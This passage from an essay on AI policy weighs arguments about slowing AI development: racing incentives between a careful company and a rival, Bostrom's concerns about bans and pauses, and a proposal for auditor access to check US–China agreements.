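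The main argument against slowing down is that others would continue. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up" (quoted in Mint, *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*). The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies reason, "If we don't do it, somebody else will" (openparliament.ca).

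Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of extinction and its rival a 20% risk, and whichever finishes first determines the outcome. If the careful company is on course to finish first but stops while the rival carries on, the risk doubles. Stopping reduces the risk only if there is more than a 50% chance that the rival stops too. The rival may also think it is the careful one, and then both companies carry on even if both would rather stop. This is a good reason for a joint agreement, but it doesn't justify racing when an agreement is possible.

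Agreements can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that a government ban might push the work into secret military projects, that enforcing a global ban might require a dangerous amount of surveillance, and that a temporary pause might become permanent. If chips kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading company pauses on its own to work on safety, but such a pause can last only until a competitor catches up, and current leads are a few months at most.

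A longer delay would therefore require the United States and China to trust each other's promises or be able to check them. Felix Choussat argues in AI Frontiers that they could check them without new technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Inspectors would still have to find any secret projects elsewhere. If they couldn't, the countries that kept the agreement would forgo the benefits of faster development while the most dangerous work continued.
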